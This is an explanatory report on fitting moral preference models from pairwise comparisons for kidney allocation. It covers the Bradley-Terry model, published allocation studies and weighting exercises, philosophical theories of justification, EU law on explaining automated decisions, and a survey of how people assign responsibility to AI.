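# Learning moral judgements from comparisons, and whether the resulting models can justify decisions as people do

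## How are moral judgements learned from comparisons?

A hospital has one kidney to give, and two patients need it. The first patient would probably gain fifteen years of life, has no dependents and has waited two years. The second would gain ten years, has two dependents and has waited four. Asking someone which of the two should get the kidney is called a pairwise comparison. Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy have collected thousands of answers to such questions and used them to fit preference models, which are statistical models that predict which option a person would choose in a new case. Some of these researchers hope that the models will one day advise doctors or set priorities in the software that matches organs to patients.

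The method is appealing for a practical reason: few people can write down their moral principles precisely enough for a computer to apply them, but nearly anybody can look at two patients and choose which one should get a kidney. The resulting model, however, only predicts choices. The patient who goes without the kidney may want a reason, and researchers disagree about whether a model learned from choices can supply one.

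### From a list of features to a fitted model

The first step is to choose the features, the properties used to describe each option, such as a patient's years on the waiting list. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose deciding which features to include and exclude by asking members of the public and medical staff what should and should not influence who gets a kidney. In the preliminary surveys they report, the vast majority ruled out race, gender, religion and wealth, and almost everyone accepted urgency, waiting time and the likelihood that the transplant would succeed. People disagreed about criminal record and number of dependents. Leaving a feature out does not fully remove its influence, since a postcode can stand in for race or wealth.

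Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, chose six features for their kidney questions: life-years gained from the transplant, dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. They mixed medical and social facts to create cases that would pose a real dilemma to people with different values. They included working hours partly because people in earlier studies had given that feature little or no weight, so a similar result would suggest that the new participants were not unusual.

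Researchers learn very little from a comparison in which one patient is better off on every feature, so the useful questions set features against each other. Keswani and colleagues used a script to create the first question in each interview. It picked two features that the participant had just called relevant, made one favour the first patient and the other favour the second, and held the remaining four equal. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer comparisons to asking people for the weights directly, because people seem better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much each should count in a conflict. Their website also lets people flip a coin, which helps to show which differences a person finds too small to matter. The number of possible conflicts grows exponentially with the number of features, so researchers have to ask about a carefully chosen subset.

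To turn the answers into a model, most of this literature relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If patient A has score $s_A$ and patient B has score $s_B$, then

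$$P(\text{B chosen over A}) = \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)}}$$

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as B's score rises further above the other. The simplest score is a weighted sum, in which each feature is multiplied by a number, called its weight, and the results are added up.

Take the two patients from the beginning, and suppose that the weights are 0.10 per life-year gained, 0.50 per dependent and 0.15 per year waited. (These weights are invented. No survey produced them.)

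- Patient A: 15 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.8
- Patient B: 10 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.15 = 2.6

The difference is 0.8. Since $e^{0.8}$ is about 2.23, the odds are 2.23 to 1 in B's favour, and the model gives B a 69% chance of being chosen. The weights also determine how features trade off against each other, so one dependent counts as much as five life-years. The choice of features matters as much as the weights. If dependents are left out of the sum and the other two weights stay the same, B's score falls to 1.6 and A becomes the favourite, with a 55% chance of being chosen.

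Fitting reverses this arithmetic. A computer starts with the answers people gave and searches for the weights that make those answers as probable as possible. If someone keeps choosing patients like A over patients like B, the fitted weight on life-years will rise, or the weights on dependents and waiting time will fall.

A Bradley-Terry model rarely fits people's choices exactly. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives a small illustration with three patients and a hundred choices for each pair. People pick *a* over *b* 63 times, *a* over *c* 72 times and *b* over *c* 58 times. The best-fitting model predicts 64, 71 and 59. It cannot match all three counts because Bradley-Terry odds multiply along a chain. If *a* beats *b* at 63 to 37 and *b* beats *c* at 58 to 42, the model has to predict that *a* beats *c* about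 70 times in a hundred, whatever people chose. The error here is trivial, but it shows that the formula assumes a certain consistency in human choices.

Once the weights are fitted, the model can score patients nobody has been asked about. Researchers usually leave some of a person's answers out of the fitting and measure the share that the model predicts correctly, called held-out accuracy. High held-out accuracy is good evidence of what the person will choose next, but weaker evidence of how they choose, because people often use shortcuts that a weighted sum misses. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from interviews, which is considering whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. The 69% figure is a forecast of the person's choice, not a measure of how much B deserves the kidney.

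Developers train language models with a version of the same procedure, comparing answers instead of patients. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, typically a neural network that takes an answer and returns a number, so that the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Hamilton and colleagues list language-model development among the current uses of the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlike the kidney sum, a reward model has no short list of named features, so nobody can read off what raised an answer's score.

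### Why nobody can mark the answers

Suppose the hospital follows the model and gives the kidney to B, and A asks why. The hospital could reply that B's two dependents added 1.0 to the score while A's five extra life-years added only 0.5. That is an explanation, an account of what produced the decision. The explanation is correct and complete, but A may still object to the decision. A justification is an account of why the decision is right or acceptable, addressed to someone who may object to it. Here it would have to give A a reason for ranking a patient without dependents lower. A rationalisation is a reason that is given after a decision but did not produce it. For example, a surgeon who picks the patient she likes better and then cites the waiting list has rationalised, even though the waiting list may be a good reason for the choice.

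Checking a model would be much easier with a ground truth, an independent record of the right answers. Some questions about kidneys have one, such as whether a patient will live ten years after a transplant, because a doctor's forecast can later be compared with what happened. The US system already uses such a forecast, the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score, which is based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. *Fixing a Mismatch* (Giorgakis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) criticises how the score treats some young patients. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* gives the formula, which is itself a weighted sum with some adjustments. For a patient without diabetes, each year of age over 25 adds 0.047, and a higher total means a shorter expected survival. Statisticians can compare those weights with what happened to real patients.

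No such comparison can show who should come first. Giorgakis and colleagues reproduce projections for patients who joined the US waiting list between 1991 and 1997. Those aged 20 to 39 could expect 14 more years without a transplant and 31 with one, while those aged 60 to 74 could expect 6 without and 10 with. A hospital that wants the most years of life from each kidney will favour the younger patient, who gains 17 years rather than 4. But a hospital that wants to help whoever is worst off could use the same figures to favour the older patient, who has 6 years left without a transplant, compared with 14 for the younger one.

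Bunnik (2023), in *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, finds that no single ethical principle for allocating scarce medical resources is widely accepted, and that the main conflict is between favouring the worst-off and maximising total benefit. Treating the sickest first can give organs to people with little chance of benefiting, while maximising benefit passes over some of the most severely ill people, which many consider unfair.

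Asking the public, which is roughly what a preference model does, would not settle the matter. The surveys that Bunnik reviews disagree with each other. In an Australian study, the general population mostly ranked principles of equity highest, while healthcare professionals ranked utility highest. In a German study, patients and their representatives favoured those with longer life expectancy and good quality of life. Even agreement would not be enough. Publics consistently want to penalise patients whose own conduct contributed to their illness, but Bunnik argues that policy should refuse, because addiction is a treatable illness largely outside the patient's control and because all patients have equal moral worth. A reader who disagrees with Bunnik would need another moral argument, not a larger survey.

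Officials have still had to choose weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation policy, planned to replace its system of fixed classes of patient with a single points score for each organ. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* shows that the candidate weights for lungs differed widely in 2020. An analysis of the policy then in force attributed 81% of the weight to closeness to the donor hospital and 3% to survival after the transplant. When members of the transplant community compared priorities in pairs, their answers implied weights of 9.8% for closeness and 19.4% for survival. The network's lung committee arrived at 6.3% and 12.9% in its second attempt at the same exercise. There is no record of right answers against which to check these weights.

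A similar exercise for kidneys drew 431 participants in early 2022. They compared priorities in pairs and rated how much more one should count on a scale from 1 to 9. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, a different calculation from Bradley-Terry, then turned the ratings into weights. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that medical urgency ranked first and ease of placement last. About 65% of the participants worked at transplant hospitals and about 1% belonged to the general public or other groups, which raises the question of whose judgements the weights express. The weights have not been used to allocate kidneys. OPTN (2025) listed the kidney project as paused in July 2025. According to *A Year in Review* (2026) by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, HRSA ordered a pause in related policy work until the network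 had dealt with organs going to patients out of turn. The lung score is in use, and HRSA reports that the network's board has since changed its weights by emergency action to make placement more efficient and reduce the distance that donor lungs travel.

### An early complete example

The 2020 study of kidney exchange by Freedman and colleagues went through every step, from asking the public an open question to building a working allocation algorithm. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a compatible donor. An exchange finds other such pairs and arranges swaps, so that each donor gives to a stranger and each patient receives from one. With many pairs, there are too many possible arrangements for people to search, and exchanges already use software to do it.

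First the team asked 100 people, recruited through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, to name four patient attributes that allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as an attribute that ought to count and 10 times as one that ought not to. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. Dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5, and the team kept only the top three. Age's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the instructions had mentioned age as an example.

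The team then gave each attribute two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 comparisons. The team fitted a Bradley-Terry score to each profile directly, without requiring it to be a weighted sum of the profile's attributes.

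| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | no major problem | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | no major problem | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | no major problem | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | no major problem | 0.011 |
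| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

These scores are on a different scale from the 1.8 and 2.6 of the worked case. Each corresponds to $e^s$, so the chance of choosing the first profile over the second is 1.000 / (1.000 + 0.236), or about 81%. A large gap between scores means that people very reliably prefer one profile, but they may prefer it only by a small margin. Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that the first patient's life is worth four times the second's.

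The scores also allow a rough check of the weighted sum. If each attribute made a fixed contribution, a history of skin cancer would always divide a profile's score by the same amount. In the table, it divides the score by between 2.9 and 4.2, depending on the patient's age and drinking. This is not a large departure from a weighted sum, but the eight profiles were very simple.

The team then used the scores only to break ties. Its algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants that the pool of pairs allows. If several arrangements reach that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. The team limited the scores to this role because participants had only chosen between one patient and another, so their answers contained no information about whether two low-scoring patients should outweigh one high-scoring patient.

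The scores affected who was matched even though they were used only to break ties. In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary algorithm and the adapted one both matched about 61.7% of pairs. The ordinary algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, but the adapted one matched pairs with the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as pairs with the lowest-scoring one. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

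The matches hardly changed when the team replaced the exact scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, running from 1 down to 0.993. Tie-breaking therefore depended almost entirely on the order of the profiles. In a points system that adds up features for thousands of different patients, the exact weights matter because they determine the order.

Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights on real patients. Age would need more than two values, the participants may not represent the population, and patients, donors and surgeons ought to have a say. The questions also did not match the algorithm's task, because participants read about waiting lists and imagined giving away a single kidney, while the algorithm arranged swaps between pairs. Because everybody's answers went into one set of scores, a minority with quite different values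 had little effect on them. Freedman and colleagues mention the alternative of modelling each person separately and combining the models' choices by vote.

### The case for building such models

Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the kidney exchange study, and Skorburg explain why people should want a machine's help with such decisions. A transplant surgeon told them about being woken at 3 a.m. after a car crash had killed a donor. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney, because the odds of a successful transplant were falling. He was groggy and had no time to look at charts. They add that he presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Hospital ethics committees do better, but their members are often short of time too, listen to some colleagues more than others, and may not share the values of the community that pays for the hospital.

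Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg draw from this a list of things that spoil moral judgement, including ignorance, forgetfulness, confusion, strong emotion and bias. People already criticise one another's judgements on these grounds, so a tool that removed such influences would hold them to standards they accept. The argument does not depend on any theory of what is truly right. They propose training a model on a surgeon's answers to hundreds of comparisons, given when the surgeon is rested, and then correcting it. Researchers could give participants more information and see whether their choices change. They could also describe patients by three, six or nine features and look for signs that the longer descriptions cause confusion. The corrected model would estimate what the surgeon would choose if informed, rational and impartial.

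The model's role would be advisory. A surgeon making a decision at 3 a.m. could be more confident if the model's judgement matched hers, and would have reason to stop and think, or to wake a colleague, if it differed. Critics worry that doctors who rely on such a tool will lose the skill of judging for themselves and will fail to notice its mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think this danger is exaggerated and smaller than the benefit, but they offer no evidence for this.

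The argument is strongest for errors caused by tiredness and haste, which a model built from calmer answers could offset, and weaker for settled prejudice. If a surgeon has always undervalued a certain kind of patient, her training answers will reflect that, and a model that agrees with her will make the prejudice seem more authoritative. The proposed corrections are meant to catch this, but in 2021 the authors had not tested all of them. People may also answer calmly without answering carefully. Freedman and colleagues' participants took an average of seven minutes to complete the whole survey, so they spent at most fifteen seconds on average on each of the 28 choices, which is less time than the surgeon had.

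Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg are doubtful about simple weights. They mock the idea of subtracting four kilograms of fault from five kilograms of dependents, and point out that a patient's children may count for much less if a court has convicted that patient of child abuse. They hope machine learning can capture more of these interactions than people can. They still want a model that works with features people recognise, so they reject two rival designs. The makers of a computer that applied a moral theory from the top down would have to pick a theory, which others would dispute. A network that learned from raw descriptions, with no list of features, might predict judgements well, but could not be used to explain to a patient why the decision went against them. When a model uses familiar features, they argue, the ones that predict a judgement at least sometimes correspond to the person's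 reasons for it, and people often deserve to know the reasons behind moral decisions that affect their lives.

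## Why should a decision about who gets what come with reasons?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg assume that patients often deserve reasons. Surveys can show how many people want reasons, but not whether anyone is owed them. Philosophers who have argued for the assumption disagree about what counts as a reason, and therefore about whether a preference model could give one. Suppose patient A asks why the kidney went to B, and the hospital replies, "Our respondents ranked people like you lower." The reply is true and easy to understand, but whether it gives A a reason depends on which theory of reasons one accepts.

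### Three theories of what the hospital owes A

The American moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would break principles that "no one could reasonably reject" (*What We Owe to Each Other*, 1998, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The principles must be suitable for regulating behaviour in general, and people's agreement to them must be informed and unforced. A hospital therefore can't defend its choice with a rule made up for one patient, or by pointing to the consent of people it misled.

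To apply the test, the hospital has to state the principle behind its choice. It then finds the strongest objection any one person would have to that principle and compares it with the strongest objection anyone would have to each alternative. If A's objection to the principle is stronger than anyone's objection to one of the alternatives, A can reasonably reject the principle. Scanlon considers objections one person at a time, so small complaints from many people don't add up to outweigh one person's grave complaint.

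Suppose the principle is that two dependents outweigh five extra years of life. A objects that she would lose fifteen years. The obvious alternative is to ignore dependents. B would object to losing ten years, and each of B's dependents would object to losing the person who looks after them. The hospital could put these objections to A. She might answer that her loss is the largest, or that the dependents could get help from someone else. Scanlon's test may not settle the argument, but every objection and reply concerns what somebody stands to lose.

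The reply about respondents is different because they lose nothing if A gets the kidney, so they have no objection to weigh against hers, however many of them there are. The hospital could instead defend the procedural principle that when reasonable people disagree about who should come first, it should follow a fair poll. People often accept votes that go against them, so A may be unable to reject this principle. But the hospital would then have to show that the poll was fair, including whom it asked, what they knew and why a poll is better than a lottery, which would have given A an even chance. A could reasonably object that most participants in the US kidney exercise of 2022 worked at transplant hospitals.

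Scanlon's theory also explains why it matters to justify the decision to A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who follows a principle that A could not reasonably reject in effect acts with her authority, and so treats her as an end and never merely as a means. Darwall's *Contractualism, Root and Branch* quotes Scanlon's view that welfare matters morally because a person could reasonably reject an argument that gave their welfare no weight. The invented kidney weights do count A's welfare, since her fifteen life-years add 1.5 to her score. But A still has no reason for why one dependent counts as much as five of those years.

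The political philosopher John Rawls was concerned with the state's power over citizens who will never agree about religion or morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Reason* defines public reason as a requirement that the rules of common life be justifiable to everyone they are meant to govern. In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) ties this requirement to a criterion of reciprocity. People who propose terms of cooperation must think that others could reasonably accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and not just because they are under someone's power or have been manipulated. He contrasts such people with citizens who would decide fundamental questions by "their own idea of the whole truth".

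Rawls applied the idea only to judges, officials and candidates for office when they argue about fundamental political questions. A surgeon choosing between two patients is well outside that scope. A national points formula backed by government authority is closer, but still some way from the constitutional questions Rawls mainly had in mind.

If public reason did apply to the formula, the reply about respondents would face a problem. Suppose two respondents both rank heavy drinkers lower, one because she thinks drinking is a sin and the other because he thinks drinkers are more likely to lose the new kidney. Patients of any religion or none can assess the claim about lost kidneys, but those who don't share the first respondent's religion have no reason to accept the claim about sin. Yet the two respondents give the same answers, so they push the fitted weight the same way. Even if researchers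 leave religion out of the list of features, religious beliefs can still affect how people choose.

Rawls considers a majority's law legitimate, even for those who opposed it, when citizens have thought like legislators and supported only laws they could justify to one another. The reply would carry some weight with A if the respondents had answered this way, but the participants in the 2020 kidney exchange study probably answered too quickly to have thought much like legislators.

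Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed an approach for institutions that have to ration care while people still disagree about principles. According to Badano (2018), Daniels thinks a wide range of answers look equally just on some questions, such as how to balance a fair chance of some benefit against using the same resources more cost-effectively. He therefore borrows Rawls's notion of pure procedural justice, which holds that when nobody has an independent test of the right result, the result of a fair procedure is just, as with a fair lottery. The kidney case is of this kind because it has no ground truth.

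Daniels and Sabin call their approach accountability for reasonableness. Two studies of how hospitals set priorities, *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say* and *SARS and hospital priority setting*, list its four conditions in similar words.

| Condition | What it requires | What A could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The public can see decisions and the rationales for them | The features, the weights and the source of the weights |
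| Relevance | Rationales rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant | A defence of counting dependents, and of counting them this much |
| Appeal | People can challenge a decision, and the institution can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments | A way to correct her record and to dispute the rule |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation ensures that the institution meets the other conditions | Some form of oversight of the hospital |

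The hospital's reply does well on publicity, since the hospital could publish the questionnaire, the weights and a description of the sample. Relevance is harder to establish because it depends on what fair-minded people would accept, which in this approach means people who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Some of them would think public opinion relevant because the public donates the kidneys, while others would say that a stranger's preference has no place in deciding who lives. The relevance condition doesn't settle this disagreement, and *Legitimate allocation of public healthcare* criticises it because it does not generally enable institutions to tell relevant reasons from irrelevant ones.

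The reply is weakest when someone appeals a decision. A might argue that counting dependents treats childless people as worth less. If the 0.50 per dependent is only an estimate of how respondents choose, it changes only when respondents give different answers, however good her argument is. Daniels and Sabin want institutions to revise decisions in response to arguments as well as evidence, so someone at the hospital would need the authority to change a weight in response to a good argument. Philosophers do something similar when they adjust principles and judgements to fit each other, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

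This is a problem for Daniels too. If a fair procedure makes its result just, it's hard to see how a new argument could show that the result is wrong. He could answer that a procedure is fair partly because the people running it listen to new arguments. But they still need some idea of what makes an argument good, which the procedure doesn't provide.

Publicity can also conflict with privacy, because a full account of why B came first would reveal details of B's health and family. A similar problem arises with individual funding requests, in which a health service decides whether to pay for one patient's treatment. Few of the jurisdictions that consider such requests publish their decisions, and *Publish or be damned* examines whether patient confidentiality justifies withholding them. A hospital can publish its general rule without identifying anybody, but A then has to trust that the hospital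 applied the rule correctly to B.

### What the reasons are for

People want reasons for several purposes, and an account that serves one may be useless for another. To show A respect, the hospital must give her a sound argument, but it is less clear whether this must be the argument that actually persuaded the hospital. Scanlon's formula tests the act against principles, so a good argument that nobody at the hospital had thought of could still show that giving B the kidney was permissible. But if A later learns that the surgeon simply liked B better, she can fairly complain that the argument she heard was a rationalisation, even if the kidney went to the right person.

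Finding an error in one patient's case requires a faithful explanation of the process. Suppose A supports two elderly parents and a clerk left them off her form. With two dependents, her score would be 2.8, higher than B's 2.6. A list of the inputs would reveal the mistake, but an argument about the value of helping dependents would not. Errors that affect many patients are sometimes easier to find. An auditor who doesn't know how a forecasting model works can still compare its survival forecasts with how long patients lived.

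To appeal, A needs both an explanation of what the hospital did and a justification for it. Without the explanation, she can't find anything to contest. An explanation that gives only the inputs and the weights lets her correct her record, but it doesn't give her an argument for the decision that she could dispute.

Reasons also help patients and doctors predict future cases, and a weighted sum is very good for this. A is 0.8 points behind and each year of waiting adds 0.15, so she would need to wait another five years and four months to match a patient in B's present position. She can plan around that prediction as long as the hospital follows the rule, whether or not the rule is a good one. But the weights don't help with a case that nobody foresaw, such as a patient who shares the care of a child with a former partner. Somebody then has to ask why dependents counted in the first place,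 and answering that requires a justification.

### The case for accuracy over explanation

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that critics of unexplained medical decisions ask for too much. Some of them believe that doctors abandon their moral responsibilities if they rely on a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. London replies that doctors already make many decisions they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They have also harmed patients by trusting theories about why a treatment ought to work. When knowledge of causes is so incomplete, London argues, it can matter more to verify that a method gets good results than to explain how it does so. The most accurate machine learning systems are often the hardest to explain,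 so insisting on explanations may mean more wrong diagnoses.

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, accept that doctors may become obliged to follow systems more accurate than they are. They object that a doctor who cannot understand a recommendation cannot discuss it properly with the patient, so the two can't make an informed decision together. This objection is serious when a patient is choosing a treatment, but it has less force in A's case, because she wanted the kidney that B got and isn't choosing between treatments.

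A could better object that London's argument works only where accuracy can be checked. Survival forecasts can be checked against what happens to patients, so London has given a good reason to use an opaque system if it forecasts better than a transparent one. The weight of 0.50 per dependent doesn't forecast anything that will happen to either patient, so it can't be checked this way.

If accuracy means predicting the respondents' choices, a more accurate model would not answer A. She may already accept that the model predicts those choices, which researchers can measure as held-out accuracy. She disputes whether they should decide who gets the kidney. A defender of the model could instead define accuracy as predicting what the surgeon would choose if rested, informed and impartial, but A could then ask why that surgeon's values should settle the matter. London's argument depends on agreement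 about what counts as success, as when a doctor and patient agree that aspirin should reduce pain. People disagree about what a successful allocation is.

London's own account of justification has the same problem. He takes it from the computer scientist William Swartout, who held that a system justifies its actions by showing that they are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". A system that recommends a drug can appeal to the accepted principles of medicine, but the main principles for allocating kidneys conflict with one another.

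Part of London's argument still applies to allocation. A hospital could use an opaque system to forecast survival, check the forecasts against what happens, and set the weights openly. London's warning about attractive theories also applies, because a hospital might choose a rule that is easy to defend in public over one that would save more lives. A patient who dies under the easily defended rule would have had a strong objection to it, which would count under Scanlon's test.

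### A double standard for machines?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated systems to an unrealistic standard, higher than the one they apply to people. They review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and suspect that critics set this standard because they overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions. The surgeon who chose a patient at 3 a.m., for example, probably couldn't say how much his liking for the patient had influenced him.

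The double standard argument, as Hill presents it in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill replies that critics are worried because AI systems are opaque in a very different way from people, not because they are more opaque. In the hospital, people have long experience of how tired or biased doctors go wrong, and they have introduced second opinions, ethics committees and complaints procedures to deal with it. They have much less experience of how a neural network goes wrong.

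The second premise is doubtful for two other reasons. If surgeons are as opaque as machines, perhaps hospitals should demand more from surgeons. It also makes sense to examine a national formula more carefully than any one surgeon, because a bad weight in the formula affects everyone on the list, while a surgeon's prejudice affects only that surgeon's patients.

Zerilli and his co-authors still argue that machines should justify decisions as people do, in terms of beliefs and aims. They think nobody needs a full account of the machinery, just as a court doesn't need a scan of a judge's brain. By this standard, the kidney model's transparency is of limited use. Its three weights and one sum are far easier to inspect than any surgeon's reasoning, but "dependents have a weight of 0.50" is not a reason that one person would normally give another. A surgeon who said that B's children needed a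 parent would reveal much less about how she decided, but she would give A a reason that A could dispute.

### What European law requires

If A's hospital is in the European Union, she has some legal rights to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with some exceptions. If the exception is based on a contract or her consent, she can still ask for a human to step in and contest the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in 2023, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, the article might cover a kidney ranking that a surgeon almost always approves.

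Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

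Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. It cannot just hand over a complex formula, but it may be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

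If the ruling applied to A's case, the hospital would have to tell her which of her data it used and how. It could usefully add that she would have come first with two dependents. An argument it thought of afterwards would not be enough, because the court requires the hospital to explain the principles the system actually applied to turn her data into a result. The hospital would not have to show that those principles are morally sound.

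Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also covers cases where a person makes the final decision. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. A person can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

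The systems in question are those listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The annex includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for healthcare services. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that it also includes emergency patient triage. In an example from the European Commission, a system that decides who is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, unless someone uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. A model that ranks patients for kidneys therefore looks high-risk if a public authority uses it.

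It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed several parts of the AI Act but did not postpone Article 86 by name. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date did not change, so on paper Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III. The wording allows a hospital to argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then, and a patient to answer that Annex III already lists the systems.

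Some patients may have to wait longer for a right to an explanation. Under the amended Article 111, the Act does not apply to operators of high-risk systems in use before the postponed date unless the design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A public hospital that installed a kidney model in early 2027 and left it unchanged might owe patients no explanation under Article 86 until August 2030.

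None of these rules requires a moral justification. The hospital could truthfully tell A that the model recommended B, that the surgeon followed the recommendation, and that each dependent added 0.50 because respondents' choices implied that weight. This would probably satisfy Article 86. A court might read "the main elements of the decision" to include the surgeon's grounds for following the model, but the surgeon would still only have to state those grounds, not defend them. Discrimination law goes further because it prohibits certain grounds, but it does not require the hospital to show that the remaining grounds are good.

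## What do people expect from an AI that makes moral decisions, and what earns their trust?

European law lets a hospital explain a decision without justifying it. Researchers who build preference models often say that the public expects more than an explanation from an AI. Two of the papers on kidney allocation support this claim by citing *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), although that study is about bail decisions.

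### Who should have to justify a decision?

The team ran two experiments with US residents, using the records of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Courts there had used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Each participant read eight short cases, which gave the defendant's record, the advice or decision, and whether the defendant committed another crime within two years. In the first experiment, a judge always followed the advice, which came from an AI program in four cases and from another judge in the other four. In the second, either the AI program or a human judge made the decision alone. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the first experiment had 200 participants and the second had 194.

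After each case, participants rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The statements covered eight notions of responsibility, with blame and praise counting as one. The table shows how much more strongly participants agreed with each statement when it was about a human. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Notion | Statement, shortened | Advisers: human minus AI | Decision-makers: human minus AI |
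|---|---|---|---|
| Task | It is their task to protect the defendant's rights | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Authority | They have the authority to do so | 0.75* | 0.89* |
| Power | They have the skills to do so | 0.65* | 0.80* |
| Obligation | They should ensure that it happens | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Answerability | They should justify their advice or decision | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Cause | Their decision led to the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
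| Blame | They should be blamed for a bad outcome | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Praise | They should be praised for a good outcome | 0.13 | 0.46* |
| Liability | They should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |

Participants agreed more strongly with the statement about justification than with any other, for both humans and AI. In the first experiment, they expected slightly less justification from AI advisers than from human ones, a significant difference of 0.167 points. In the second, which was about decision-makers, the difference was close to zero and not significant. The second experiment could have missed a small difference, but probably not one much larger than 0.167 points. Participants rated both humans and AI, so some may have matched their answers to seem consistent. They did not do this throughout, however, because they credited humans with much more authority and skill.

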